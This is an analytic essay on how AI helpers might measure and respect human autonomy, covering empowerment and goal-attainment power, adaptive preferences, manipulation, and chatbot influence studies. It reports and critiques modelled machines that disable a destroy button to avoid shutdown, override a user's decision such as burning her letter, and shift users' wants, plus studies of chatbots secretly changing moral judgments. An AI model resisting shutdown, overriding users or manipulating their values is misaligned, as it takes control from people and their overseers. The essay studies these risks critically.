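Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. But the sample was small, and the problems came from programming competitions, which differ a good deal from ordinary software. It is also hard to tell how much the theory of empowerment contributed, since the method simply completes what is predictable, and someone could have thought of that without the theory.

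The more serious question is whether people should be left only their unpredictable choices. In programming this is mostly fine, because programmers don't mind who types a closing bracket. But Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that take a person's predictable actions for her. Tom did this when he booked Lisbon for Ruth, having found her choice predictable. Enoch's Christian Scientist will predictably refuse a blood transfusion, so her refusal carries almost no information. Yet it is one of the most important decisions of her life, and she would certainly want to make it herself.

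### From control to goals

Heitzig and Potham think empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals. They build their 2026 measure, which may be called goal-attainment power, from possible goals instead. They treat a goal as the set of states in which it is attained, so Ruth's goal of studying in Lisbon is the set of all states in which she is studying there. The helper considers many goals Ruth might have and calculates how well she could attain each.

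For each goal, the helper calculates a number C between 0 and 1:

- If the goal is already attained, C = 1.
- If everything is over and the goal hasn't been attained, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C is the value it will have on average at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

One can calculate C by working backwards from the goal. Suppose Ruth must first win a place in Lisbon (probability 0.9) and then find a room (probability 0.8). She gets one attempt at each, and γ is 0.95. Once she has the place, C = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Before she applies, C = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.76, or about 0.65. C is the probability that she attains the goal, discounted by γ for each step it takes.

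These probabilities depend on how Ruth would behave if she had the goal, including her mistakes, and on what other people and the helper would do.

Her power, in bits, combines the values of C for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C²

Suppose there are three goals, and ignore discounting. One is already attained, and Ruth could attain either of the others with certainty. The squares of her probabilities add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she had only a 50% chance of attaining each of the other two, the squares would add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and her power would be about 0.58 bits, which is one bit less.

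Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms. The formula adds up a separate term for each goal mainly because they require that a goal that is equally attainable in two situations not affect which of them gives her more power. Goals she can't attain must add nothing. Delaying everything equally mustn't change how two situations compare, which implies that each term is a power of C. Finally, if her life divides into two unrelated parts, her total power must be the sum of her power in each, which requires the logarithm. For example, three possibilities in one part and four in the other make twelve combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4.

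An axiom that favours reliability requires the exponent to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham think someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose only between two coin tosses. They set the exponent to 2 for reasons of symmetry. If Ruth can bring about any of four outcomes for certain, her power is 2 bits. If each of the four happens with probability 1/4 whatever she does, the squared probabilities add up to 1/4 and her power is −2 bits. They interpret this as nature having all the power and Ruth having none.

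The reliability axiom has a less attractive consequence. Suppose Ruth has already attained one goal and has a 50% chance of attaining each of two others, and Tom can change those chances to 90% and 10%. Her power would rise from 0.58 bits to log₂ (1 + 0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.86, so by this measure he should do it. But the goal that drops to 10% may be the one she has cared about all her life. The formula can't reflect this because another axiom, neutrality, requires that power not depend on *which* goals are attainable. The formula would also miss the loss suffered by Wall's farmer, who has plenty of occupations to choose from but has lost the farm he built his life around.

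Someone also has to write the list of goals. If it counts thirty nearly identical courses as thirty goals, Tom can considerably increase Ruth's measured power by adding courses that differ only in their timetables. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest counting every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But the result then depends on how finely the helper distinguishes states. For example, the grandmother's wish for a house without spirits would not count if no two states in the helper's model differed in whether the house had spirits.

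### What a helper guided by power would do

Heitzig and Potham also worked out how a machine would behave if it tried to increase this kind of power. They proved some results in very simple models and offered others as conjectures, but none comes from an experiment.

An agent promoting a person's power would offer her a limited number of options, assuming she sometimes picks the wrong one and does so more often when there are more options. With k options, she picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational she is. Her power is greatest when k is about e^β − 1, which is about 6 if β is 2.

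| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 |

A machine that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Limiting the number of options is a clear improvement, but the limit depends heavily on β. Someone who picks the wrong option from a menu of six 40% of the time is not choosing very well. With β at 3, the best menu has about 19 options, and with β at 5 it has about 147. A helper who underestimated Ruth's competence would hide options she could have handled, while believing he was increasing her power.

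The machine would also ask for confirmation. In this model, a person wants the machine to do either A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The machine can commit in advance to waiting until she has given the same order several times in a row. If she contradicts herself, she has to start again. With γ at 0.99, the value of C for whichever goal she has is 0.891 if the machine obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once for confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks twice. So it should ask once and then obey. Tom would likewise do well to ask Ruth once whether she is sure about her letter and then post it.

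Heitzig and Potham expect the machine to make binding commitments about its behaviour whenever it can, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. In an earlier version of the theory, set out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the machine assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They admit that this isn't realistic, but they chose it because it gives the machine a reason to rule actions out.

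A commitment of this kind can leave the machine's behavior unchanged. In the example for which the paper gives a proof, the machine commits itself to the policy it would have followed anyway. Ruth gains because she can now predict what it will do, but she doesn't gain any say over it.

This matters when the two choices don't leave her equally powerful. Suppose Ruth has written her letter turning down Lisbon. If Tom posts it, she will be certain of attaining any of three goals on his list, so her future power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If he burns it, she will be certain of attaining any of five, so her future power is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The measure gives the goal she has chosen no more weight than any other. If Tom looked only at her future power, he would burn the letter unless he had already promised to post whatever she wrote. The confirmation model avoids this problem because A and B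 leave her equally powerful and the machine has committed itself to obeying her.

Heitzig and Potham's model of a machine with an off switch raises a similar problem. The person has more power while the machine is active and helping her. The machine can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button because its destruction would permanently reduce her power. It usually enables the pause button, but not if she would press it too often or lose too much power while the machine is paused. In one simulation, where she had 100 bits of power with its help and 90 without, it enabled the pause button only if she would press it less than about one time in eleven. If Tom applied this reasoning, he would let Ruth ask him to stop helping for an afternoon but prevent her from dismissing him for good.

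They also expect the machine to give someone the means to harm herself only if it predicts that she most probably won't harm herself. This is ordinary paternalism, except that the machine protects her future power instead of her welfare.

Because any such formula will miss something, Heitzig and Potham want the machine to choose at random, favouring actions that lead to more power, rather than strictly maximise the formula. At a moderate setting, an action that leads to one more bit of power might be eight times as likely as the alternative. This reduces the damage when the formula is only slightly wrong about which action is better, but it wouldn't help Ruth much if the formula strongly favoured burning her letter.

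Heitzig and Potham also consider letting the machine learn something about what people want and give more weight to goals that a person probably has. If it became certain that Ruth wanted only to study in Lisbon, maximising her weighted power would mean maximising her chance of getting there, so the machine would be satisfying her preferences again. Du and colleagues also wanted to combine the two approaches, and their grid experiment shows why, since the assistant that knew the goal was faster.

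### Which parts of autonomy the measures capture

A helper concerned with autonomy could widen someone's range of options, increase her power to reach her goals, improve her deliberation, or protect her authority to decide. Empowerment mainly measures the range of options. It counts the distinct outcomes she can bring about and discounts those she can't bring about reliably, but it gives choosing a career no more weight than choosing a parking space. Goal-attainment power measures both her range of options and her power to reach her goals. It is a more convincing measure because it allows for mistakes and a goal can be as large as a career.

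Neither measure gives a machine much reason to help people deliberate about their goals. Heitzig and Potham's machine has a reason to explain things clearly and teach useful skills, since people then make fewer mistakes in pursuing whatever goals they have. But it has no reason to help Ruth work out whether Lisbon is worth wanting. It measures how well she could pursue each goal on the list, and the result is the same whether she came to her own goal through careful thought, habit or pressure from her father.

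Goal-attainment power leaves out a person's authority to decide. Clara, the contented servant, has a master who would bring about whatever she asked for, so C is close to 1 for every goal on the list, and she has more goal-attainment power than almost anyone. Her empowerment is also very high, because her requests *could* determine nearly everything that happens to her. Her effective empowerment is low, because she never asks for anything and so her actions carry no information. A helper who wanted to raise it would have to get her to start making choices, which seems to make it a better measure, but it doesn't distinguish Clara from the lawyer who joined a strict convent. The lawyer is just as predictable, so her effective empowerment is just as low, although she has thought about her life more carefully than most people do.

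Other researchers test assistants' behaviour directly instead of calculating anyone's power. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, which found that language models' effective empowerment correlated closely with their performance on web tasks. This is useful for evaluating the models, but it concerns their control over websites, not the user's control over her life. *HumanAgencyBench*, also from 2025, is closer to what a helper needs. It scores assistants on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, correcting misinformation, keeping social boundaries, and not manipulating the user's values. Several of these concern deliberation or authority, which the formulas don't measure. Assistants at the time gave low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on not manipulating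 users' values, so an assistant can leave decisions to people and still influence what they decide.

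## When the helper can change what the other agent wants

Suppose the university in Lisbon has very few places and Ruth probably won't get one. Tom can help her apply, or he can spend the winter persuading her that Lisbon is overrated. If he persuades her, she will want to stay at home, which she can already do, so he will have satisfied her preference only by changing it.

### Sour grapes

People sometimes change their own wants to fit what they can get. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and decides that they are too green. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published in 1983) uses this example of an adaptive preference to challenge utilitarianism. If only the fox's wants count, keeping him from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his wants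 can hardly justify keeping him away.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the fox stops wanting the grapes unconsciously, as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Someone who deliberately trained himself to want less might be governing himself rather well. The fox also falsely believes the grapes are sour, so a defender of informed preferences could say that he would want them if he knew they were ripe. That argument wouldn't apply to a fox who knew they were ripe but had lost his appetite for them.

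Elster objects to satisfying wants of this kind for two reasons. If wants adapt without limit, any arrangement will satisfy them, so a helper who is told to satisfy them has no guidance. And even when the helper has some guidance, satisfying a want that has shrunk to match what is available doesn't seem good enough.

Still, adapting is often sensible. La Fontaine suggests that the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain, and a retired footballer who comes to enjoy coaching is better off than one who spends thirty years missing the game. Adaptation is more worrying when someone else controls which options are within reach. A helper who could lower the trellis shouldn't treat the fox's lack of appetite for the grapes as a reason to leave it where it is.

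### Raising satisfaction from 0.2 to 1

Suppose Ruth wants to go to Lisbon and has a 0.2 probability of getting there, but could certainly stay at home. If Tom makes her want to stay at home instead, the probability that she gets what she wants rises from 0.2 to 1. Helping with her application could at best match that and would usually do worse. A helper who maximises satisfaction should therefore change her mind, unless doing so has some large drawback.

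Ruth's goal-attainment power, by contrast, doesn't change. Heitzig and Potham devised this measure of how well she could attain each possible goal if she had it, and Tom has changed which goal she has but not how well she would do at either. With only these two goals and no discounting, her power is log₂ (0.2² + 1²) = log₂ 1.04, or about 0.06 bits, both before and after the switch. This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Heitzig and Potham.

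A helper guided by this measure therefore has no incentive to manipulate Ruth, which is an advantage over maximising satisfaction, but he also has no reason to avoid manipulating her. If Tom wanted her at home to feed his cat, he could talk her out of going to Lisbon without reducing measured power. If doing so freed an hour in which he could increase someone else's power, the total would go up, and by this measure he ought to do it.

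The incentive to manipulate returns if the helper gives more weight to goals that Ruth probably has. Suppose he gives a weight of 0.9 to whichever goal he thinks she has and 0.1 to the other. Before the switch, the weighted sum is (0.9 × 0.04) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.136. Afterwards it is (0.1 × 0.04) + (0.9 × 1) = 0.904, a gain of about 2.7 bits. He could prevent this by fixing the weights in advance, but then he would keep serving her old goals even if she changed her mind for good reasons.

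*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a machine could change people's wants without anyone intending it. In one example, Bob would hate to be shown conspiracy theories, but would want more of them once he had become a conspiracy theorist. The first theory is worth −100 by his present wants, and each later one is worth 100 by his new wants. Showing him one theory at each step brings the running total to −100, then 0, then 100, while leaving him alone keeps it at 0. A machine that maximizes his total satisfaction over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

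Judging everything by Bob's original wants would protect him, but the same rule would be bad for people in other situations. If a man starts therapy approving of his own unhealthy ways of thinking, a chatbot that served his original wants would encourage that thinking. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A machine that served that ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it while he was miserable.

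Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is far too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows a machine to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, this rule allows the machine only to do nothing.

They also point out that people's intuitions can change when the story does, even if the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the −100 is Bob's first month of piano lessons, and he loves every month after that. Most people would then approve of his teacher. So a helper can't tell good influence from bad just by knowing what someone wants before and after it, and how strongly.

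### Agents made to order

Someone who creates new agents, rather than changing an existing one like Bob, can choose what they want from the start. Ngo therefore worried that naively maximising agency, by which he meant the ability to achieve one's goals, would lead to creating agents who want only something easy, such as for grass to be green.

A reader replied that Ngo was confusing agency with satisfaction. To the reader, agents make their own decisions and try to make the world more to their liking. A being who is content as long as grass is green has nothing to do, so creating a billion such beings would add a lot of satisfaction but almost no agency.

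The reader seems right about autonomy, but Ngo's objection still applies to his own definition. A designer could also create agents who like to water a lawn every morning. They would have something to do and would succeed at it by their own efforts, but they would hardly be running their lives in any interesting sense. Goal-attainment power doesn't reward the designer for choosing easy wants, because it covers goals the agents don't have. But it could give a high score to very capable agents who only ever wanted to water the lawn.

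The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different difficulty. Brainwashing a man until he wants only to play tic-tac-toe obviously fails to respect his agency. But suppose an engineer builds a mind that wants only to play tic-tac-toe from the start, and lets it play. Byrnes couldn't see whom this would harm, or why it would be worse than never building the mind. Evolution gave Byrnes hunger and a sex drive without his consent, and an engineer has to give a mind some drives, or it will only act at random.

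The brainwasher overrides the man's plans, his values and his view about being brainwashed. The new mind has no earlier wishes for the engineer to override, so Ruth's complaint that a decision was hers doesn't apply. The comparison with evolution is less convincing, because people can weigh hunger against their other drives and decide to fast, while a mind that wants only tic-tac-toe has no other drive to weigh against it. Someone who wants to increase autonomy therefore has little reason to build such a mind, even if building it wrongs nobody.

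Philosophers disagree about a more practical case, a machine designed to want to serve people. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends creating such machines against the view that this would be a new form of slavery. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if the machines had moral status, designing them as willing servants would violate their autonomy. The machine had no earlier wishes for its designer to override, so a defender of Bales's conclusion would do better to object that the designer made a being able to reflect on its life and then arranged for it never to want a different one. Clara, the contented servant, may be in much the same position, although nobody designed her.

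### Argument and manipulation

Tom can't completely avoid influencing Ruth. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form many of their preferences through dealing with other people, tools and institutions, so an AI system that people use for long enough will affect what they want. If a system satisfies people's expressed preferences, that alone doesn't show whether it respects them or got their agreement by shaping what they want.

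They therefore propose limits on how a system may change someone. One is inner coherence, which requires that the system not create too much conflict among a person's momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and general values. Another is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person not reject what happened when she judges it by the preferences she ends up with.

These limits would rule out an app that kept Ruth scrolling until two in the morning when she wants to get up early and study. But a thorough manipulator could pass both tests, just as he could satisfy Frankfurt's account of autonomy, by changing her wants, goals and values together. The coherence test could also count against honest argument, because telling someone how her cheap shirts were made may put her habits in conflict with her values for years. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep people's beliefs well grounded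 and to limit manipulation directly, and their proposal would have to rely mostly on those requirements to tell manipulation from honest argument.

It may be more useful to look at how the influence works. If Tom tells Ruth why he thinks Lisbon would disappoint her, she can check his reasons and reject them. If he gets three friends to mention Lisbon's crime rate whenever they see her, the plan depends on her not finding out. Influence that would still work if the person discovered it is usually more respectable, which is close to Christman's historical test of whether someone would have resisted the influence if she had noticed it. But openness is an imperfect guide, because nagging can be objectionable even though it's completely open, and it's fine to teach a five-year-old to read even though she can't assess the reasons for learning.

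A list of forbidden methods is easier to apply. *HumanAgencyBench* deducts five points from an assistant that directly presses a user to abandon a stated value, and three from one that subtly steers the user away from it. Its examples of subtle steering include unsolicited counterarguments, which good friends often offer. The rule makes more sense for a product that millions of people consult, since even a slight bias could push them all in the same direction.

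Too little influence is also a risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. It cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued that some experiences change people's values substantially. A year in Lisbon might do this to Ruth. The paper suggests that the assistant should update its picture of a user's values quickly, which would help if the year abroad changed hers. But the assistant would update just as quickly if it had changed her values itself.

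### Addiction

Kanwal and Tran note that in public health and psychology, it is considered legitimate to try to change the preferences behind smoking and drug use. The 2024 forum proposal to optimise for agency went further. It would have an AI intervene whenever the AI judged that someone had lost agency to addiction.

The easiest case is the reluctant smoker, who wants to be rid of his craving. If he asks Tom for a pill that removes it, giving him the pill restores some of his control over his life. Slipping it into his coffee would take the decision away from him, just as secretly giving the diabetic her insulin would take away hers. If a contented smoker has considered the risks, removing his craving would override his own view of how to live. He might well thank Tom afterwards, but by then he would have lost the craving that would have made him object.

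A harder case is someone who is content only because years of addiction have made him stop caring about anything else. He may tell Tom exactly what the contented smoker says. If Tom believes him, Tom will leave him addicted. If Tom assumes that such people never speak for themselves, he can justify curing anybody of any strong attachment. What the man said before he was addicted is some evidence, but not decisive, because people also change their minds for ordinary reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some.

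If a craving halves a man's chance of attaining each goal on the list, removing it multiplies the sum of squared probabilities by four and raises his power by 2 bits. A helper who maximised goal-attainment power would therefore remove it whether the man begged for the cure or refused it. The measure gives a reasonable account of how addiction harms him, but his view of being cured counts only if it affects what he could achieve.

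### Doing what people intend

A helper can change what people want without planning to. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this could happen with AI systems that faithfully do what people intend. Such a system's recommendations affect the intentions it is supposed to serve. People with simple, predictable goals are also easier to please, so a system that optimises for approval may learn to simplify people's goals.

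People may not notice when a helper changes what they want, because they can feel in control without knowing where their thoughts came from. According to the psychological research that Mitelut and colleagues review, people feel in control when events match what they expected or intended, and sometimes merely because they had a thought before acting.

Researchers simulated a learning program observing a person who chose at random among four actions. One always gave a reward of 1, and the others gave 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 one time in a hundred, so the average reward was 1 for all four. Yet over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the program rated the action that could give 10 best 31% of the time and the one that could give 100 only 18%. The researchers then let the program's recommendations affect how the person valued the actions. They report that this could change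 the person's values drastically, even when the program's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

The first result depends on a program that weights recent payoffs heavily, and averaging over a longer period should remove much of the bias. The simulations show that a well-meaning system could narrow people's choices, but they don't establish the paper's stronger claim that such systems will converge on doing so.

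Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to evaluate people's agency separately from their requests. They measure agency by adding up the value of the goals open to a person, where a goal's value depends on its contribution to her well-being and her ability to achieve it. To prevent gains on one goal from offsetting the loss of another, they multiply a goal's new value by a penalty factor whenever that value has fallen.

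As written, the penalty fails when a goal loses all its value. Suppose Ruth has goals worth 4 and 3, and an action doubles the value of the first and reduces the second to zero. The total rises from 7 to 8, and the penalty changes nothing, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. Penalising the amount lost would fix this. If losses counted double, the action would score 4 − 6 = −2. But even the corrected formula would permit Tom to talk Ruth out of Lisbon. Both goals would still be open to her, and if their value depends on her well-being rather than her current wants, neither would have lost value.

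### What chatbots do to people's judgment

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could deliberately change the moral judgments of 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table gives average ratings for the 26 people the chatbot pushed in both directions.

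| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot argued for strictness** | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| **Chatbot argued for leniency** | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| **Neutral chatbot** | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The changes lasted, but the design makes them hard to interpret. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The neutral scenarios started near the middle, so they are a poor check on this drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but this is weak evidence. Some participants may also have changed their minds because they heard a good argument, in which case only the secrecy was objectionable.

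*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary use instead, analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A language model rated the conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

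A user who hands over a moral judgment may get an answer she already agreed with, so the potential for harm doesn't show that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, they found users who showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs, and some of these users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The researchers detected no distorted value judgments, but their method relied on users revealing the problem in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might never see a problem. The ratings are also rough, since the validation test counted the model as agreeing with a human rater if it came within one step on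 a four-step scale.

These users mostly asked for verdicts and scripts, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I say", and accepted the answers. Few were victims of anything like Tom's campaign against Lisbon. The problem also seems to have grown. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

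In that sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for distortion. They also did so when they had adopted distorted beliefs, but much less often when they had acted against their values, presumably because many of them regretted it. Training an assistant on such ratings would therefore discourage influence that people notice and dislike, but reward some of the influence that they don't notice. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry by using a model that predicts which responses people will prefer to select among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

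## Whose autonomy counts and what to do when it conflicts

Tom has mostly had to think about Ruth, who is clearly capable of running her own life. A helper with several recipients has to decide whose autonomy counts, and what to do when giving one of them more control leaves another with less.

### Children and animals

A two-year-old has strong preferences but can't yet step back and ask whether they are worth having. On most accounts of autonomy, she has little or none to respect, which is why Darwall doesn't treat a toddler's refusal of broccoli as decisive. A helper can still promote the autonomy she will have later. Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", so adults shouldn't close off choices that children will be able to make for themselves when they grow up.

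Protecting a child's future autonomy can't mean keeping every future open, because time spent practicing the violin can't be spent on gymnastics. This aim also gives no weight to what the child wants now, though an eight-year-old's view of her own haircut surely deserves some. Parents usually hand over decisions gradually, letting children choose their haircuts long before they let them decide about operations. A helper that classified people as either autonomous or not would miss this gradual change.

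The philosopher Warren Quinn distinguishes two parts of morality. The morality of humanity concerns the welfare of others, while the morality of respect protects the authority of rational agents to direct their own lives, even badly. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, finds it plausible that many animals come under the first but not the second. On this view, a farmer who moves a hen from a cage to a yard improves its welfare but doesn't restore its authority over its own life, because the hen never had that authority.

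The 2024 proposal to optimise for agency includes animals, even fish, which would become practically immortal. It doesn't cover what herons and other animals that eat fish would then live on.

### Finding the agents

Measures of power can't settle who has autonomy. Something can have empowerment as long as its actions affect its later state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates empowerment for two simulated pendulums connected by a tendon, but nobody is obliged to give a pendulum control over its movement.

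An artificial helper may have the more basic problem of identifying agents at all. If its model describes the world only as particles, the model doesn't separate Ruth from her chair. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed, roughly, that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. If Ruth's bus stopped going to the library, she would take another one. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, although the engineer who designed the thermostat would have wired it differently for a cooler.

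This test is a good start, but too many things pass it. Ruth's father's firm would stop advertising if it drove customers away, and a chess program in training would change its play if the rules changed. A helper would still have to decide whether to count the firm as well as the people in it. And a machine that promoted the agency of whatever passed the test might find it easier to build simple things that pass than to help Ruth.

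The machine that Heitzig and Potham designed starts with a list of humans, so it doesn't have to find them. They expect questions about who counts as human to arise if the machine has to deal with very large populations. They also mention that one could calculate a group's power from the goals its members can attain together. That would include a village's ability to keep its school open, which no villager has alone. But a strict sect might have a lot of collective power because its members have so little individual power.

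### Respect without welfare

Mogensen asks whether we could owe respect to a being that has no welfare at all. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on her reasons, reliably judges what is worth doing, understands her situation, and acquired her values without manipulation. But she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A life can go well or badly only for a being that is capable of such feelings.
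2. Artemis governs herself by reasoning, and none of the abilities she needs for this require such feelings.
3. A being can therefore be autonomous without having any welfare.
4. Some of our duties to people rest on respect for their autonomy, not on concern for their welfare.
5. We can therefore wrong Artemis by interfering with her, even though we can't benefit or harm her.

The first premise is the most controversial. Artemis can have as many satisfied preferences as Ruth in the thin sense economists use, so someone who equates welfare with preference satisfaction will conclude that she has welfare after all. Mogensen answers that what is good for someone can't be something she feels indifferent to. When people do what they think they ought to do although nothing about it appeals to them, we normally think they have acted against their own interests. That would be hard to explain if achieving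 any aim were good for the person who has it.

To support the fourth premise, he imagines a man who secretly adds meat to his vegan housemate's lentil stew, in amounts too small for her to taste. This is wrong whether the man does it for her health or because he thinks she needs the protein to look after her sick mother, and whether she avoids meat for her own sake or on moral grounds. Respecting her therefore involves more than deferring to her views about her own good.

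Mogensen also uses David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, who are conscious but have no feelings. Killing any number of them to give a hamster a huckleberry seems monstrous, and Mogensen thinks their autonomy best explains why. The example is persuasive, but it may work only because the Vulcans are conscious. Many people would not react the same way to destroying "zombies", imaginary beings physically just like us but with no inner experience. Mogensen leaves open whether an autonomous being must be conscious, but suggests that it might have to be, because conscious experience may be part of what justifies our beliefs about what we see. He thinks the question could soon matter in practice, since AI systems might become rational agents without acquiring emotions.

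Even if Artemis can demand that others leave her alone, she may not be able to demand their help. Mogensen thinks our duties to aid others depend on their welfare. Someone who asks for money for food has a claim on us that he wouldn't have if he wanted the money for his church, even if he cared more about the church. This counts against a general duty to promote autonomy, because a helper with that aim would have as much reason to fund Artemis's projects as Ruth's studies. Tom could reply that he is Ruth's friend, and that friends support each other's plans without checking whether they will benefit anyone. That seems true of friends, but it is less clear that a stranger or a government should do the same.

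### Two readers and one book

A helper who knows whose autonomy counts must still decide what to do when their wishes conflict. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with matters that society should leave to the individual, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He formalised a very weak version of this idea, which requires only that at least two people each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes. He showed that even this requirement can conflict with the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another if everybody prefers it.

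His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

- **a:** Prude reads the book.
- **b:** Lewd reads the book.
- **c:** Nobody reads it.

Prude would like nobody to read it, but, as Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains, he thinks there is less danger in reading it himself than in letting Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. If x > y means that someone prefers x to y, their preferences are:

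- **Prude:** c > a > b
- **Lewd:** a > b > c

A helper who tries to combine these preferences into one ranking gets three results:

1. Whether Prude reads the book is his own business, so his preference decides between a and c, and c ranks above a.
2. Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business, so b ranks above c.
3. Both men prefer a to b, so a ranks above b.

Together these form a cycle, a > b > c > a, so whichever outcome the helper picks, another ranks above it. If he lets each man decide for himself, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. Respecting people's decisions can therefore leave everyone with less of what they want. If the helper instead acts on the preference the two men share, he takes the book from Lewd, who wants to read it, and gives it to Prude, who doesn't.

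Allan Gibbard and others replied that the two men could make a deal, with Prude agreeing to read the book if Lewd promises not to. If both agree freely, they get the outcome they prefer and nobody overrides anyone. This is a reasonable answer, but it works only if they make the deal themselves, since a helper who imposed it would take both decisions away from them. Someone would also have to check that Prude read the book and Lewd did not.

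Defining freedom differently may not help either. On Pettit's republican account, people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that a formal version of this account is so similar to Sen's condition that it leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Chappell thinks a helper who values autonomy should ignore people's preferences about how others live. Suppose a young man wants to leave his Amish community and everyone else in it wants him to stay. In Chappell's view, the helper should give their wishes no weight, however many of them there are. But if a curse would kill them all when he left, their wish to stay alive would count, because it is about their own lives.

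The same rule removes the cycle in Sen's example:

| | All preferences | Preferences about own reading only |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | c > a > b | b and c equal, both > a |
| **Lewd** | a > b > c | b > a and c, which are equal |

Prude still doesn't want to read the book, but his views on Lewd's reading no longer count, so b and c are equal for him. Both men now rank b above a. Lewd ranks b above c, and Prude ranks c above a, without objection from the other. The combined ranking is b > c > a, so Lewd gets the book.

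However, the rule can exclude what people care about most. Ruth's wish that her brother have his operation is about his life, but it would be strange for Tom, as her friend, to ignore it. A milder version would ignore such wishes only when they conflict with the other person's decision. Ruth's wish would then count as long as her brother wanted the operation too.

Both versions require the helper to know whose life a preference is about. Suppose Ruth's father wants her to stay in town. He could describe this as wanting to live near his daughter, which seems to be about his life, or as wanting his daughter to live near him, which seems to be about hers. Most people would say that his wish shouldn't decide the matter because where Ruth lives is up to her. But they would be assuming that the decision is hers, which the rule was supposed to help establish. A wife's wish that her husband sleep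 with nobody else raises the same difficulty, because it concerns both his body and her marriage.

### Helping one person at another's expense

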